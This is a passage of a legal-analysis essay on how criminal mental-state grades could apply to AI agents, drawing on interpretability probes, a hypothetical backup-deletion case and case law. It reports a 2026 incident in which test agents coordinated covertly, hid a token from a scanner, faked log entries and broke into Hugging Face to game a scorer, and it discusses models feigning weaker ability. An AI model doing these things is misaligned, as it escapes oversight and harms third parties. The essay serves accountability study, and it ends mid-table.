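If π is 0.5 and f is 0.05, and a probe that detects 90 per cent of cases finds nothing, there is still a 10 per cent chance that the agent considered the risk. If the probe detects only half of cases, that chance is 34 per cent. Researchers can measure s most easily on agents that visibly considered a risk, for instance in their written reasoning, but a probe may do worse on agents that wrote nothing about it.

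*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) shows that a probe cannot prove that a state is absent if it gives the same reading for the states the investigator wants to tell apart. For example, a probe that responds to any thought about backups would give the same reading for "there is another copy" and "there is no other copy". Adding another probe helps only if it separates states that the others don't.

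If a court ever had to grade the agent's state of mind, this difficulty would not affect a charge of negligence. Proof of a higher grade also satisfies a requirement of negligence, so the prosecutor need not show that the agent was unaware of the risk. The difficulty would matter if the charge were recklessness and the defence argued that the agent never thought of the risk. The defence would then need only to raise a reasonable doubt, and a well-tested probe that found no sign of such a thought might be enough.

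### Why the agent considered no risk

An agent can overlook a risk for several reasons, and its internals are more useful for telling these reasons apart. Suppose the inventory no longer shows whether other copies exist, but a note in the folder reads "RF=1, no offsite". RF stands for replication factor, the number of copies a storage system keeps, so a competent administrator would understand from the note that this is the only copy. The agent deletes the folder without considering whether another copy exists.

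| What happened | Test | Grade or excuse |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never opened the note | Search the log for the note's text, then rerun the agent with the text in view | Negligence if a reasonable administrator would have opened the note, otherwise no fault |
| It read the note and knew what "RF=1" means, but did not make the connection | Ask it the meaning in a separate session, then rerun the deletion with a general reminder to check first | Negligence |
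| It represented the folder as the only copy, but this did not reach the decision | Read the fact with a probe, then strengthen it at the step where the agent issues the command | Negligence, or a higher grade if the agent could have reported the fact at the time |
| It could not have understood the note | Try many prompts, then fine-tune it on similar notes | An excuse if the law considers ability, otherwise negligence |

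The agent's failure to open a note is one of the few omissions an investigator can prove, because a complete log contains everything the agent read during the task. That failure is not automatically an excuse. The *Model Penal Code* judges a failure to perceive a risk in light of "the circumstances known to him". If the inventory listed a file called "read before deleting", the agent knew enough to open it, but if the note was one of ten thousand files called "notes.txt", a reasonable administrator might have missed it too.

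An agent that knows the abbreviation but doesn't apply it has what Simons calls latent knowledge, meaning that it would have reached the right conclusion with a moment's thought. Simons's example is a burglar who breaks in after dark without thinking about whether it is night. It seems odd to excuse him on that ground, but counting latent knowledge as awareness would partly erase the distinction between noticing a risk and having reason to notice it. Read literally, Washington's statute goes further and treats a person as knowing a fact if he has information that would lead a reasonable man to believe it. On that reading, the agent that read the note knew that it was deleting the only copy.

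The investigator has to ask whether the agent was aware of the risk in deleting this particular folder, since almost any capable model will agree that deleting unchecked folders can destroy data. Simons describes a Colorado case in which a drunk driver hit a car with children in it. The court found enough evidence that he was reckless towards the children because he had disregarded the risk that any car on the road might have children in it. Simons points out that if such general awareness is enough, many or most cases of negligence become recklessness. An agent would then be reckless whenever it lost a backup, as long as it could explain why backups matter.

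Another weakness of the reminder test is that an agent that stops after a reminder may only have become more timid. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that when a probe signalled an error, prompting the model again fixed wrong reasoning and spoiled correct reasoning at similar rates. The investigator should therefore give the same reminder to an agent facing a folder whose note reads "RF=3, two offsite". If the agent stops there too, the test has not shown that it understood the note.

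Reruns can also show whether the failure was a lapse or a standing limitation. Greenberg's *But What Does that Say About Me?* discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people are responsible when their ability to respond to reasons malfunctions, as when they forget to check the brakes, if they can easily and reliably do what they failed to do. An agent that reads such notes correctly in 97 of 100 reruns had a lapse in something it can do reliably, while one that reads them correctly in only three was probably lucky those times.

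Greenberg objects that a malfunction does not by itself reflect badly on anyone, and thinks blame also requires ill will or too little good will. The investigator could also test for this roughly, by writing some notes that matter only to the customer and others that matter to the agent's own task, such as a warning that deleting the folder will make the task fail. If the agent reads only the second kind carefully, its oversight looks more like a lack of concern.

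### Information that never reaches the decision

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) gives a medical example of a representation that a model does not act on. A linear classifier on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model, separated hazardous from harmless cases written by physicians almost perfectly (AUC 0.982), but the model's own answers flagged only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 percentage points. The size of the gap is uncertain because AUC measures how well the classifier ranks cases, while the second figure is a detection rate.

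According to the paper's title, mechanistic methods could not correct these errors, which makes the intervention test harder to interpret. If the investigator strengthens "only copy" and the agent still deletes the folder, the agent may have known and not cared, or the intervention may have failed to connect the fact to the choice.

An investigator can also look at the model's output scores, which is easier than training a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) had a model judge whether conclusions followed from premises. Its answers were unreliable, but the difference between the scores it gave to "yes" and "no" just before answering ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 88.7 per cent of the time. The information had reached the output scores but was lost when the model turned them into an answer. For the agent, the investigator should first check which other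 commands were likely at the moment of deletion. If "ask the customer" had a probability of 30 per cent after the agent read "RF=1", and almost none after it read "RF=3", the note did influence the choice. The agent would then not be a case in which the information never reached the decision, though it might still have been unable to report why it hesitated.

### An agent that could not have known

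The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended punishment for negligence, provided the person had "the normal capacities, physical and mental" to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use them. Greenberg explains that these capacities include the ability to think before acting and to tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one. On Hart's view, an agent that failed to make the connection has an excuse only if it could not have understood the note.

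But an investigator can't easily prove that an agent lacked the ability. Mahran proves that a model at least as discerning as its evaluator can imitate a weaker one, and that no test of behaviour can detect an exact imitation. Anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a model can't do something is therefore assuming that the model cooperated. In the backup case, an agent that understood the note and wanted to hide this could fail every prompt. Fine-tuning makes such concealment harder to sustain, but a failure to learn still doesn't prove inability.

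Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, because it may teach the agent something it didn't know. If the training examples explain that "RF=1" means a single copy, success afterwards doesn't show that the agent knew this when it deleted the folder. The examples should instead reward careful reading of notes in plain language and never mention replication. If the agent then interprets "RF=1" correctly, it probably knew the abbreviation before fine-tuning.

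### Should the law ask about an AI's state of mind?

Even a complete account of why the agent overlooked the risk would not show whether its failure was a gross deviation from reasonable care. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a provision much like the Code's, leaves that judgement to the jury. As with recklessness, evidence from internals could show only what the agent knew and was trying to do.

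Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should not depend on evidence from inside the network. They hold that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do, and that if liability required an intention, people could escape it by letting a program do the work. They propose that the law presume programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where a human would be liable only for purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and deploy the program should have to act reasonably. Where the law already applies negligence or a stricter standard, it should apply the same standard to AI.

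Their main reason is that subjective standards exist to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court required proof that a defendant prosecuted for online threats understood that he was putting others in fear, because people might otherwise censor themselves. An AI program has no liberty to protect, and fear of prosecution does not deter it from speaking.

This argument is convincing for the program but weaker for the people who would be held liable, because fear of liability can deter them. That deterrence may be acceptable when the question is who compensates the customer. It is harder to accept when the penalty is prison, where the Code by default requires at least recklessness. Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law at the start but apply their proposal only to defamation and copyright. Their presumption would also treat the loss as intended in every version of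 the backup case where it was foreseeable, which would remove the distinctions on which a criminal sentence depends.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more selective. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. They draw on experiments that test whether agents persist in their goals, so their approach leaves more room for evidence about how a system works.

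An objective standard still covers only foreseeable harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, argue that foreseeability limits every kind of legal liability and that some machine-learning systems cause harm that is not legally foreseeable. They propose a compensation fund, paid for at least partly by the industry, for victims who would otherwise get nothing.

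*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) argues that erratic behaviour is itself a foreseeable risk of using AI. In a 1949 case it cites, a company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat ran out of one machine soaked in fuel, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The company was liable because an explosion was foreseeable, even if the rat's part in it was not. This reasoning fits the backup case better. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would overlook this particular abbreviation, but anyone who lets an agent delete files can foresee that it may destroy something valuable.

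### Whose care should the agent match?

A reasonable human is the most familiar standard. Rane stresses that this is different from the average human, who sometimes texts while driving. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack at the edge of his land despite his neighbour's repeated warnings about fire. The haystack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's property, and the court rejected the man's defence that he was not intelligent enough to see the danger. On this standard, an agent that could not understand the note would be as negligent as one that could. But an ordinary person might not know what "RF=1" means, so the standard could also excuse an agent that should have known.

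If the standard were another model of similar ability, researchers could measure it. They could give a hundred comparable agents the same folder and count how many delete it. The count would establish what is usual, but Rane's example of texting drivers shows that usual behavior can be unreasonable. Models trained on similar data may share a blind spot, and the standard would excuse all of them.

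The same model at its best is closer to Hart's idea of capacity. The investigator would give the agent more time and a general instruction to be careful, then check whether it noticed the risk. The instruction must not come from someone who already knows where the danger was. In *Graham v. Connor*, which Rane cites, the Supreme Court held that police use of force must be judged from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". A reminder to look up abbreviations in notes would rely on that kind of hindsight.

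It is also unclear which of the model's limits should count in its favour. Simons reports that the Code's commentary adjusts the reasonable person for factors such as age and health, but not for temperament. An agent that can keep only a short text in view might resemble a person with poor eyesight, while a tendency to rush looks like temperament. If weaker models were held to a lower standard, a company could reduce its liability by deploying a worse one.

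A reasonable professional seems the best standard for the backup case. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. If a company replaces an administrator with such a system, it is fair to expect the same care. Ayres and Balkin similarly argue that people should not get a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one. A competent administrator would know the abbreviation, so an agent that read the note and missed its meaning would be negligent, whatever its own abilities.

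Even this standard may be too low. An administrator with ten thousand notes to read in a morning could reasonably skip most of them, but an agent might search them all for a mention of copies in a few seconds. Rane, writing about algorithms used by the police, treats the human standard as only a lower bound. If checking takes the agent almost no effort, a court could reasonably expect it to check where a person would not.

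## Whose state of mind counts, and when?

In the backup case, one agent reads an inventory and soon after deletes a folder. But agents now work for days at a time, take thousands of steps and sometimes share a job with hundreds of copies. By the time an agent deletes a folder, it may have lost its note of the risk, or a different copy may have made the note.

The rule of concurrence concerns timing as well as cause. The Code's test is whether a person "acted" purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, so the person must have that state of mind during the act. A woman who borrows a bicycle and decides a week later to keep it has not committed larceny at common law, because she did not intend to steal it when she took it.

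### One agent over thousands of steps

Each step has its own activations, and the software running the model stores some of them for later steps to use. Later steps can use them only while the earlier text remains in the context, the text the model can take in at once. When the context fills up, the software often replaces older text with a summary. The model can no longer use information the summary leaves out unless it finds that information again.

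Suppose the agent reads the inventory at step 40 and estimates a 0.4 chance that the folder is the last copy. A summary at step 2,000 omits this possibility, and the agent deletes the folder at step 3,000, when its estimate is 0.02. The investigator should measure the agent's state as it issues the command and read the reasoning that leads up to it. This evidence supports a finding of negligence at most. Averaging the two estimates gives 0.21, an estimate the agent never held, and using the higher one would blame the agent for disregarding a risk it no longer had in mind.

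A low reading is harder to interpret if the note is still in the context, because people also know things they are not thinking about. If a reminder just before the delete command makes the agent stop, the agent had probably overlooked the note, which counts against conscious disregard. If it deletes the folder anyway, the result doesn't show whether it had the risk in mind the first time.

Even if the agent was unaware of the risk at step 3,000, courts can look for an earlier act it committed while aware. In *People v. Decina* (1956), a driver had an epileptic seizure at the wheel and his car killed four children. New York's highest court allowed the prosecution because he had chosen to drive knowing that he was prone to seizures. Similarly, if the agent wrote a script at step 41 to delete the folder later, the investigator should measure the agent's state at step 41, when it still put the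 risk at 0.4. The culpable act might also be leaving the warning out of the summary, if the agent wrote the summary itself while still representing the risk. If the software cut the text automatically, the agent did nothing wrong at that point.

Courts sometimes treat a series of acts as one. In *Thabo Meli v R* (1954), four men struck a man on the head as part of a plan to kill him, took him for dead and rolled him over a low cliff, where he died of exposure. The Privy Council, a British court that heard appeals from overseas territories, refused to separate the blow from the disposal of the body. The same argument is weak when applied to Claude Mythos 5, which often acknowledged possible harm to real systems soon after committing to its plan, but almost never when it published the malicious package. The four men were wrong about when their victim died, while Mythos 5 apparently came to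 believe that there would be no victim. Extending the rule to such cases would nearly eliminate the concurrence requirement for long tasks, because many of them begin with some thought of what could go wrong.

An agent may also become aware of a harm only after causing it. Suppose the agent learns at step 3,001 that it has deleted the last copy of the folder, which will stay in a recycle bin for thirty days. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep holding a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had done nothing about a danger he had created. On that reasoning, the agent's failure to restore the folder would be a separate wrong, and its state of mind during those thirty days would determine the grade of guilt.

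### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

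Many of the agents could not complete their tasks as intended, because the specified flaw did not give them access. They had worked out how to generate the flags, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used that flaw. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions more. This difference concerns motive, which rarely affects the grade of guilt. On either account, the agents chose the break-in as a means to an end, so it was purposeful.

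METR's evidence was the text of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR could not query the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. So METR could not restart one of those agents at the moment it joined the attack, or change the agent's beliefs to see whether it would still have joined. The table shows what some of the reasoning would support if a person had written it.

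| What an agent wrote | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra" | Knowledge that the access was unauthorised |
| The attack was "outside intended scope", but the task was impossible and peers were doing it, so it should continue | The same knowledge, and a decision to go ahead |
| A scanner was rejecting files that contained a token, so it should disguise the token | Knowledge that a safeguard stood in the way |
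| A key could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, so it should hold back | Awareness of a risk of damage, which it then avoided |

The reasoning that METR read strongly suggests that at least the agents that wrote it knew they were cheating, although Fortune (2026) had raised the possibility in late July that the models did not see it that way. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it, and a person who had left such notes would have little defence on state of mind. On damage, METR's findings fit a Hugging Face employee's comment to Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The findings are evidence of purpose towards the break-in, knowledge that nobody had authorised it and, for damage, awareness of a risk in at least one agent.

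These findings do not cover all 700 agents equally, because METR checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents knew they were doing something unintended. It also left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the two models involved in the attack and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Even the record of actions is less reliable than usual, because agents had learned to fake entries in it. METR found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small tests. METR also looked for agents trying to falsify their written reasoning and found none, so that reasoning is fairly good evidence of what the agents were aware of.

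It is weaker evidence of why they acted. The Decoder reported in July that METR wanted investigations of such incidents to examine which "motives" drove them and how training produced those motives. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover training. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting infrastructure they were not supposed to use, so habit may explain part of what they did. If so, an agent might still join the attack after learning that Hugging Face had no information about the scorer or the tasks.

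The agents ran on only two models but did not all act alike. One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another, which had found the leaked credentials and devised the first successful attack, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering. A grade therefore applies to a particular run and not to the weights, since copies of the same model can read different things and reach different conclusions.

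Even within a single run, technical resets sometimes returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, and one agent saw messages it did not remember sending. If an investigator had asked that agent about them, it could have sincerely denied sending them. A person who forgets a crime is still guilty of it, so the investigator needs evidence from the time of the act. Other agents left scripts that reported back to the board when the scorer ran, after the agents had finished. The network was not active when such a script ran, so the relevant state is the agent's state when it set up the script.

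### Adding up what the copies knew

Suppose three copies of the model share the disk-cleaning job. One reads that the company keeps no backups elsewhere, another sees that the folder's duplicate on the same server has been lost, and a third deletes the folder. Together they had enough information to know that the folder was the last copy, but none of them knew it.

American courts have faced this problem with companies. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the required reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. The appeals court approved, since a company could otherwise avoid knowledge by dividing up its work. Critics object that this creates a state of mind that nobody had. In *United States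 v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another appeals court rejected the approach for fraud claims against the government because it would punish companies for facts they could have put together but didn't.

The critics' objection is stronger for the three copies than for a bank. A bank can ask its employees to share what they know, and may be at fault if it doesn't, but the copies might have had no way to communicate. Under the functional meaning of awareness, the investigator can ask whether the facts were ever available together in one place. If the first two copies posted their findings on a board and the third read both posts before deleting the folder, its activations may show that it concluded the folder was the last copy. If it never read them, no network represented the folder as the last copy, and "the group knew" means only that somebody could have worked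 it out.

The doctrine is hardly needed in the Hugging Face case, since individual agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. OpenAI's staff are a better example of scattered knowledge. OpenAI says that responders had by late June linked suspicious activity to agents using the store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not recognise the board's existence or significance. The implications for the company are a separate question from what any agent knew.

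Even if the facts known to separate copies can be combined, their aims are much harder to combine. If one copy wants the customer's data gone and another deletes the folder only to free space, the two do not make a single agent that deleted the folder in order to destroy the data.

### Agents that do not know the plan

Sometimes only one party knows the whole plan, and others carry it out. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and told her that it was medicine for the baby. The nurse left it on a shelf, and a five-year-old child gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, because the law treated the child as her instrument. Section 2.06 of the Code likewise holds a person accountable if he has the state of mind that an offence requires and causes an "innocent or irresponsible person" to carry out the conduct.

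AI systems often work this way, with one agent dividing a task among others. A coordinating agent whose goal is to destroy the customer's data could tell a second agent that a copy exists and ask it to delete the folder. A probe of the second agent would correctly find no awareness of the loss. The relevant activations are the coordinator's, at the step where it wrote the instruction. An investigator should also check whether the coordinator leaves out such facts in harmless tasks, since it may simply write short instructions.

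Most of the agents that METR describes were not innocent in this sense. One coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But agents often recognised that the work was unauthorised, so legally they would look more like accomplices than like the child with the laudanum. One agent may be an exception. It used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and one of METR's AI analysts suggested that, as far as the agent knew, the owner might have approved this. But the agent had described the change as temporary network diagnostics, which makes an innocent explanation unlikely.

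### The model and its character

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and others describe chatbots as playing characters. Training gives most of them the character of a helpful assistant, and a prompt can replace it with another, such as a ruthless hacker. If a model writes a story in which a villain erases a backup, its activations may represent the villain's aim in detail even though no data are at risk. A readout of that aim would not be evidence of purpose in the legal sense.

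When the character can issue real commands, however, knowledge depends on whether the model represents the loss as real, and purpose depends on which aim leads it to choose the command, as they do for a model that thinks it is in a test.

Knowledge probably depends less on the character than purpose does, because the facts about the backup come from the inventory. An investigator could test this by rerunning the task with different characters and asking each how many copies exist. If the hacker seeks out the last copy and the assistant does not, the prompt changed the aim. The deletion would still be purposeful, because the hacker's aim led to the choice of command, but it would not show that the model pursues the same aim when it plays the assistant.

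## What would such a finding change, in court and in development?

Even if an investigator proved that the agent in the backup case knew it was deleting the customer's last copy, no prosecutor could charge the agent. Criminal law applies to human beings and to organisations with legal personality, and an AI system is property. *Operational Agency* notes that Idaho and Utah have passed statutes denying AI personhood. The finding could still affect a case against the people who built or ran the agent, and help a developer decide what to repair.

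Prosecutors faced a version of this problem after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and charged the safety driver, who had been watching a streaming device and later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### Computer-misuse law after the 2026 incidents

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes intentional access to obtain information. It also covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, explain how the Act might apply to companies whose agents break into other people's systems. They think a prosecutor could use the recklessness provision against a company that switched off a capable model's safeguards and tested its hacking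 skills while it was connected to the outside world.

However, recklessness in this provision applies only to the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional. OpenAI may have run a serious risk that its agents would escape, but there is no sign that its staff meant them to enter Hugging Face's systems. The precedents that Cohen and her colleagues cite do not solve this problem. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose program copied itself across university, government and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a carmaker's remote update had allegedly damaged customers' cars. The harm was unexpected in both cases, but a person had chosen to send software to machines that belonged to others.

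Former officials disagree about how far the Act reaches. Kiran Raj, who worked on cybersecurity at the Justice Department, said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to its maker. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

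British law has a similar gap. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a person who knowingly does an unauthorised act and is reckless about whether it will impair a computer. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that "doing an act" includes "causing an act to be done", which might cover the use of an agent. But the recklessness concerns the effects of an act the person knows about, so it does not seem to apply to someone who had no idea the agent was attacking a third party.

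Reading the agents' activations would not fill either gap. Even if a perfect probe showed that every agent knew it had no permission, the agents could not be defendants.

### Investigations, a lawsuit and a bill

In June 2026, an executive order told the US attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Three months later, FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models with the intention of committing a crime. That description would not cover an accidental escape from a test.

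States have done more. Fifteen attorneys general ordered OpenAI to keep all its materials on the Hugging Face attack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware, which had approved the company's restructuring a year earlier, also served one (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California sued on 16 November. No criminal charge over the attack appears to have been filed by then.

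California's case is civil and does not depend on what the agents knew. Its central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology without adequate safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The complaint also claims that the company admitted more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators and had made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Incidents that staff knew about before July would be far better evidence of the company's state of mind than anything in the agents' activations. Later incidents would be weak evidence of what it knew when it ran the test.

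A US Senate bill could give an agent's internal states more weight in court. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage, in the words of MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. If the final text attaches recklessness to the agent, a court would have to decide whether the software consciously disregarded a risk, and both sides would want evidence from its internals. They would not need that evidence if the word describes only the operator. The bill's test for developers is easier to apply. They would be liable for failing to install reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack, and records of capability tests would usually settle whether they did.

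Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) described a second obstacle for victims. A major AI provider's updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. In the backup case, the company that deployed the agent might have to compensate its customer and recover nothing from the developer.

### Punish the system, or learn about its makers?

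*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (Kingston, 2018) summarises three ways of applying criminal law to AI, proposed by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy. The first treats the system as an innocent agent, so that a person who uses it to commit a crime can be guilty. Under the second, a programmer or user can be guilty if they knew that an offence was a natural and probable consequence of using the system. The third holds the system itself guilty, which is easiest for offences with no mental element, such as speeding by a self-driving car. For more serious offences, a court would need to find mens rea in the system, and evidence from its internals would become central.

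Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, doubts that punishing an agent would achieve anything. If the punishment applies to one running copy, a user can open a new session and start again, and if it applies to the model, it also falls on every copy that did nothing wrong. The Hugging Face attack strengthens the second objection, because copies of the same model made different choices. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch argue that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, by analogy with corporations, but they prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability.

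*Operational Agency* treats an AI system's design and conduct as evidence about the people behind it, and does not punish the system itself. It uses the system's objective as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what its makers could have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. One of its examples is a Cruise driverless car that dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it in October 2023. The car's sensors had tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and carried out a routine manoeuvre to pull over. The fault lay in a particular step of the car's processing, which resulted from a design decision that a court could examine.

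Krook counts how often existing law would leave a party unpunished in five situations, such as one where a user asks an agent to make lots of money and finds that it has set up a pyramid scheme. He considers four parties in each situation: the user, the agent, the developer and any people the agent hires. Of the twenty resulting cases, the party is clearly liable in one and not liable in nine. In the other ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence.

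The count overstates the gap because five of the nine results concern the agent, which cannot be liable in any situation, and because a crime can have a guilty party even if most of the others involved are innocent. The ten conditional results matter more here because they depend on what people knew. Krook suggests that internal tests and audits could show that the developer knew its agent might commit a crime. He also notes that the common law is reluctant to punish people for failing to act.

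### What the developer knew, and when

Two older American cases described in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* suggest what prosecutors would need. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the design flaw and accepted the danger to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. In *People v. Knoller*, a woman's dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their building. She had been warned repeatedly, there had been about 30 earlier incidents, and she admitted she was not strong enough to control them. The jury convicted her of offences including second-degree murder. California's Supreme Court later held that the mental state for that offence requires awareness of endangering another person's life.

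A probe's reading could be a warning of this kind, but only once somebody at the company learns of it. Suppose the developer of the disk-cleaning agent tests it in March. In 30 of 1,000 trial deletions, a probe indicates that the agent recognised a last copy and deleted it anyway. The developer releases the agent in May, and the customer loses the backup in June.

If the manager who approved the release had read the test report, the report is evidence that the manager consciously took a risk. If nobody opened the report, the company should have known of the risk, which points to negligence. If the manager cancelled the test because they strongly suspected what it would find, a prosecutor could argue wilful blindness. If nobody ran the probe until July, it might show what the agent knew in June, but not what the staff knew.

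*Operational Agency* would go further and attribute to developers any risk that their system's logs recorded, which is reasonable if someone could easily have read the logs. It would do the same for risks that appear in the training data. That is too broad, because a large model's training data include mentions of almost every known danger, including the loss of backups. In either case, under the Code, a developer who should have known of the risk but didn't would be negligent, not knowing or reckless.

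If probe readings can incriminate a developer, the developer has a reason not to take any. Cohen and her colleagues instead advise companies to record their reasons for every decision about safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It would also prove that the company was aware of the risk, so it helps only if the risk was reasonable and the precautions were sensible. A rule that covers what developers had reason to know, like the one in the Senate bill, weakens the incentive not to take readings.

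The evidence also has to be preserved. An investigator can recompute the activations from the June deletion if the developer has kept the exact weights, the text in the agent's context and the software settings, but a log of commands alone is not enough. The attorneys general who told OpenAI to preserve its materials were helping to keep such a reconstruction possible, whether or not they had activations in mind.

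### How strong must a probe be?

The earlier calculation for a probe that finds nothing has a counterpart for one that fires. With π now the prior probability that the agent knew of the loss, s the probe's detection rate (its sensitivity) and f its false-alarm rate (so that 1 − f is its specificity), Bayes' rule gives

P(knew | probe fires) = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

If a probe has 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and the other evidence leaves even odds that a deletion was knowing, a positive reading raises that probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. If only one such deletion in 100 is knowing, a positive reading raises the probability to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 per cent. Among 10,000 deletions, the probe would correctly flag 90 of the 100 knowing ones and wrongly flag 990 of the rest.

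The meaning of a reading depends on how the case came to the investigator's attention. The starting odds might be near even for an agent whose written reasoning already looks suspicious, but would be much lower for one that an automatic scan picked out of thousands.

In most civil cases, including claims for compensation, the claimant has to show that a fact is more likely than not to be true. A few civil matters require clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts generally refuse to express as a number. The table gives the highest false-alarm rate at which a probe with 90 per cent sensitivity could meet each standard without further evidence, using 75 and 95 per cent as illustrative thresholds for the two higher standards.

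| Standard of proof | Probability needed | Highest false-alarm rate, starting from even odds | Highest false-alarm rate, starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | over 50% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Clear and convincing | 75% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 95% | 4.7% | 0.05% |

A probe with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate could therefore help to win a civil case that was already evenly balanced, but it could not secure a conviction alone. To be 95 per cent confident that a probe reaches the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, an investigator would need to test it on more than 6,000 cases in which the agent did not know of the loss, without a single false alarm.

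A second probe helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Positive results from two independent probes of this quality would raise a probability of 1 in 100 to 45 per cent. If both probes respond to the word "only" in the inventory, the second adds almost nothing. The error rates must also hold for the kind of case before the court, and Cooney's results on hidden beliefs give reason to doubt that they do.

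A developer can act on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor can. Suppose the agent's software pauses whenever the probe fires so that a person can check the folder, which takes $5 worth of their time. If a lost backup costs $5,000, the check is worth making whenever it has more than a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a loss. A reading that leaves an 8 per cent chance is therefore a good reason to pause, though it would be useless to a prosecutor.

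### A different repair for each grade

The scores from the backup case show why a developer would want to know the grade of guilt. Deleting the folder normally earns the agent 10 for the space it frees, and compressing it earns 8.

| Grade | What is wrong | Repair | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
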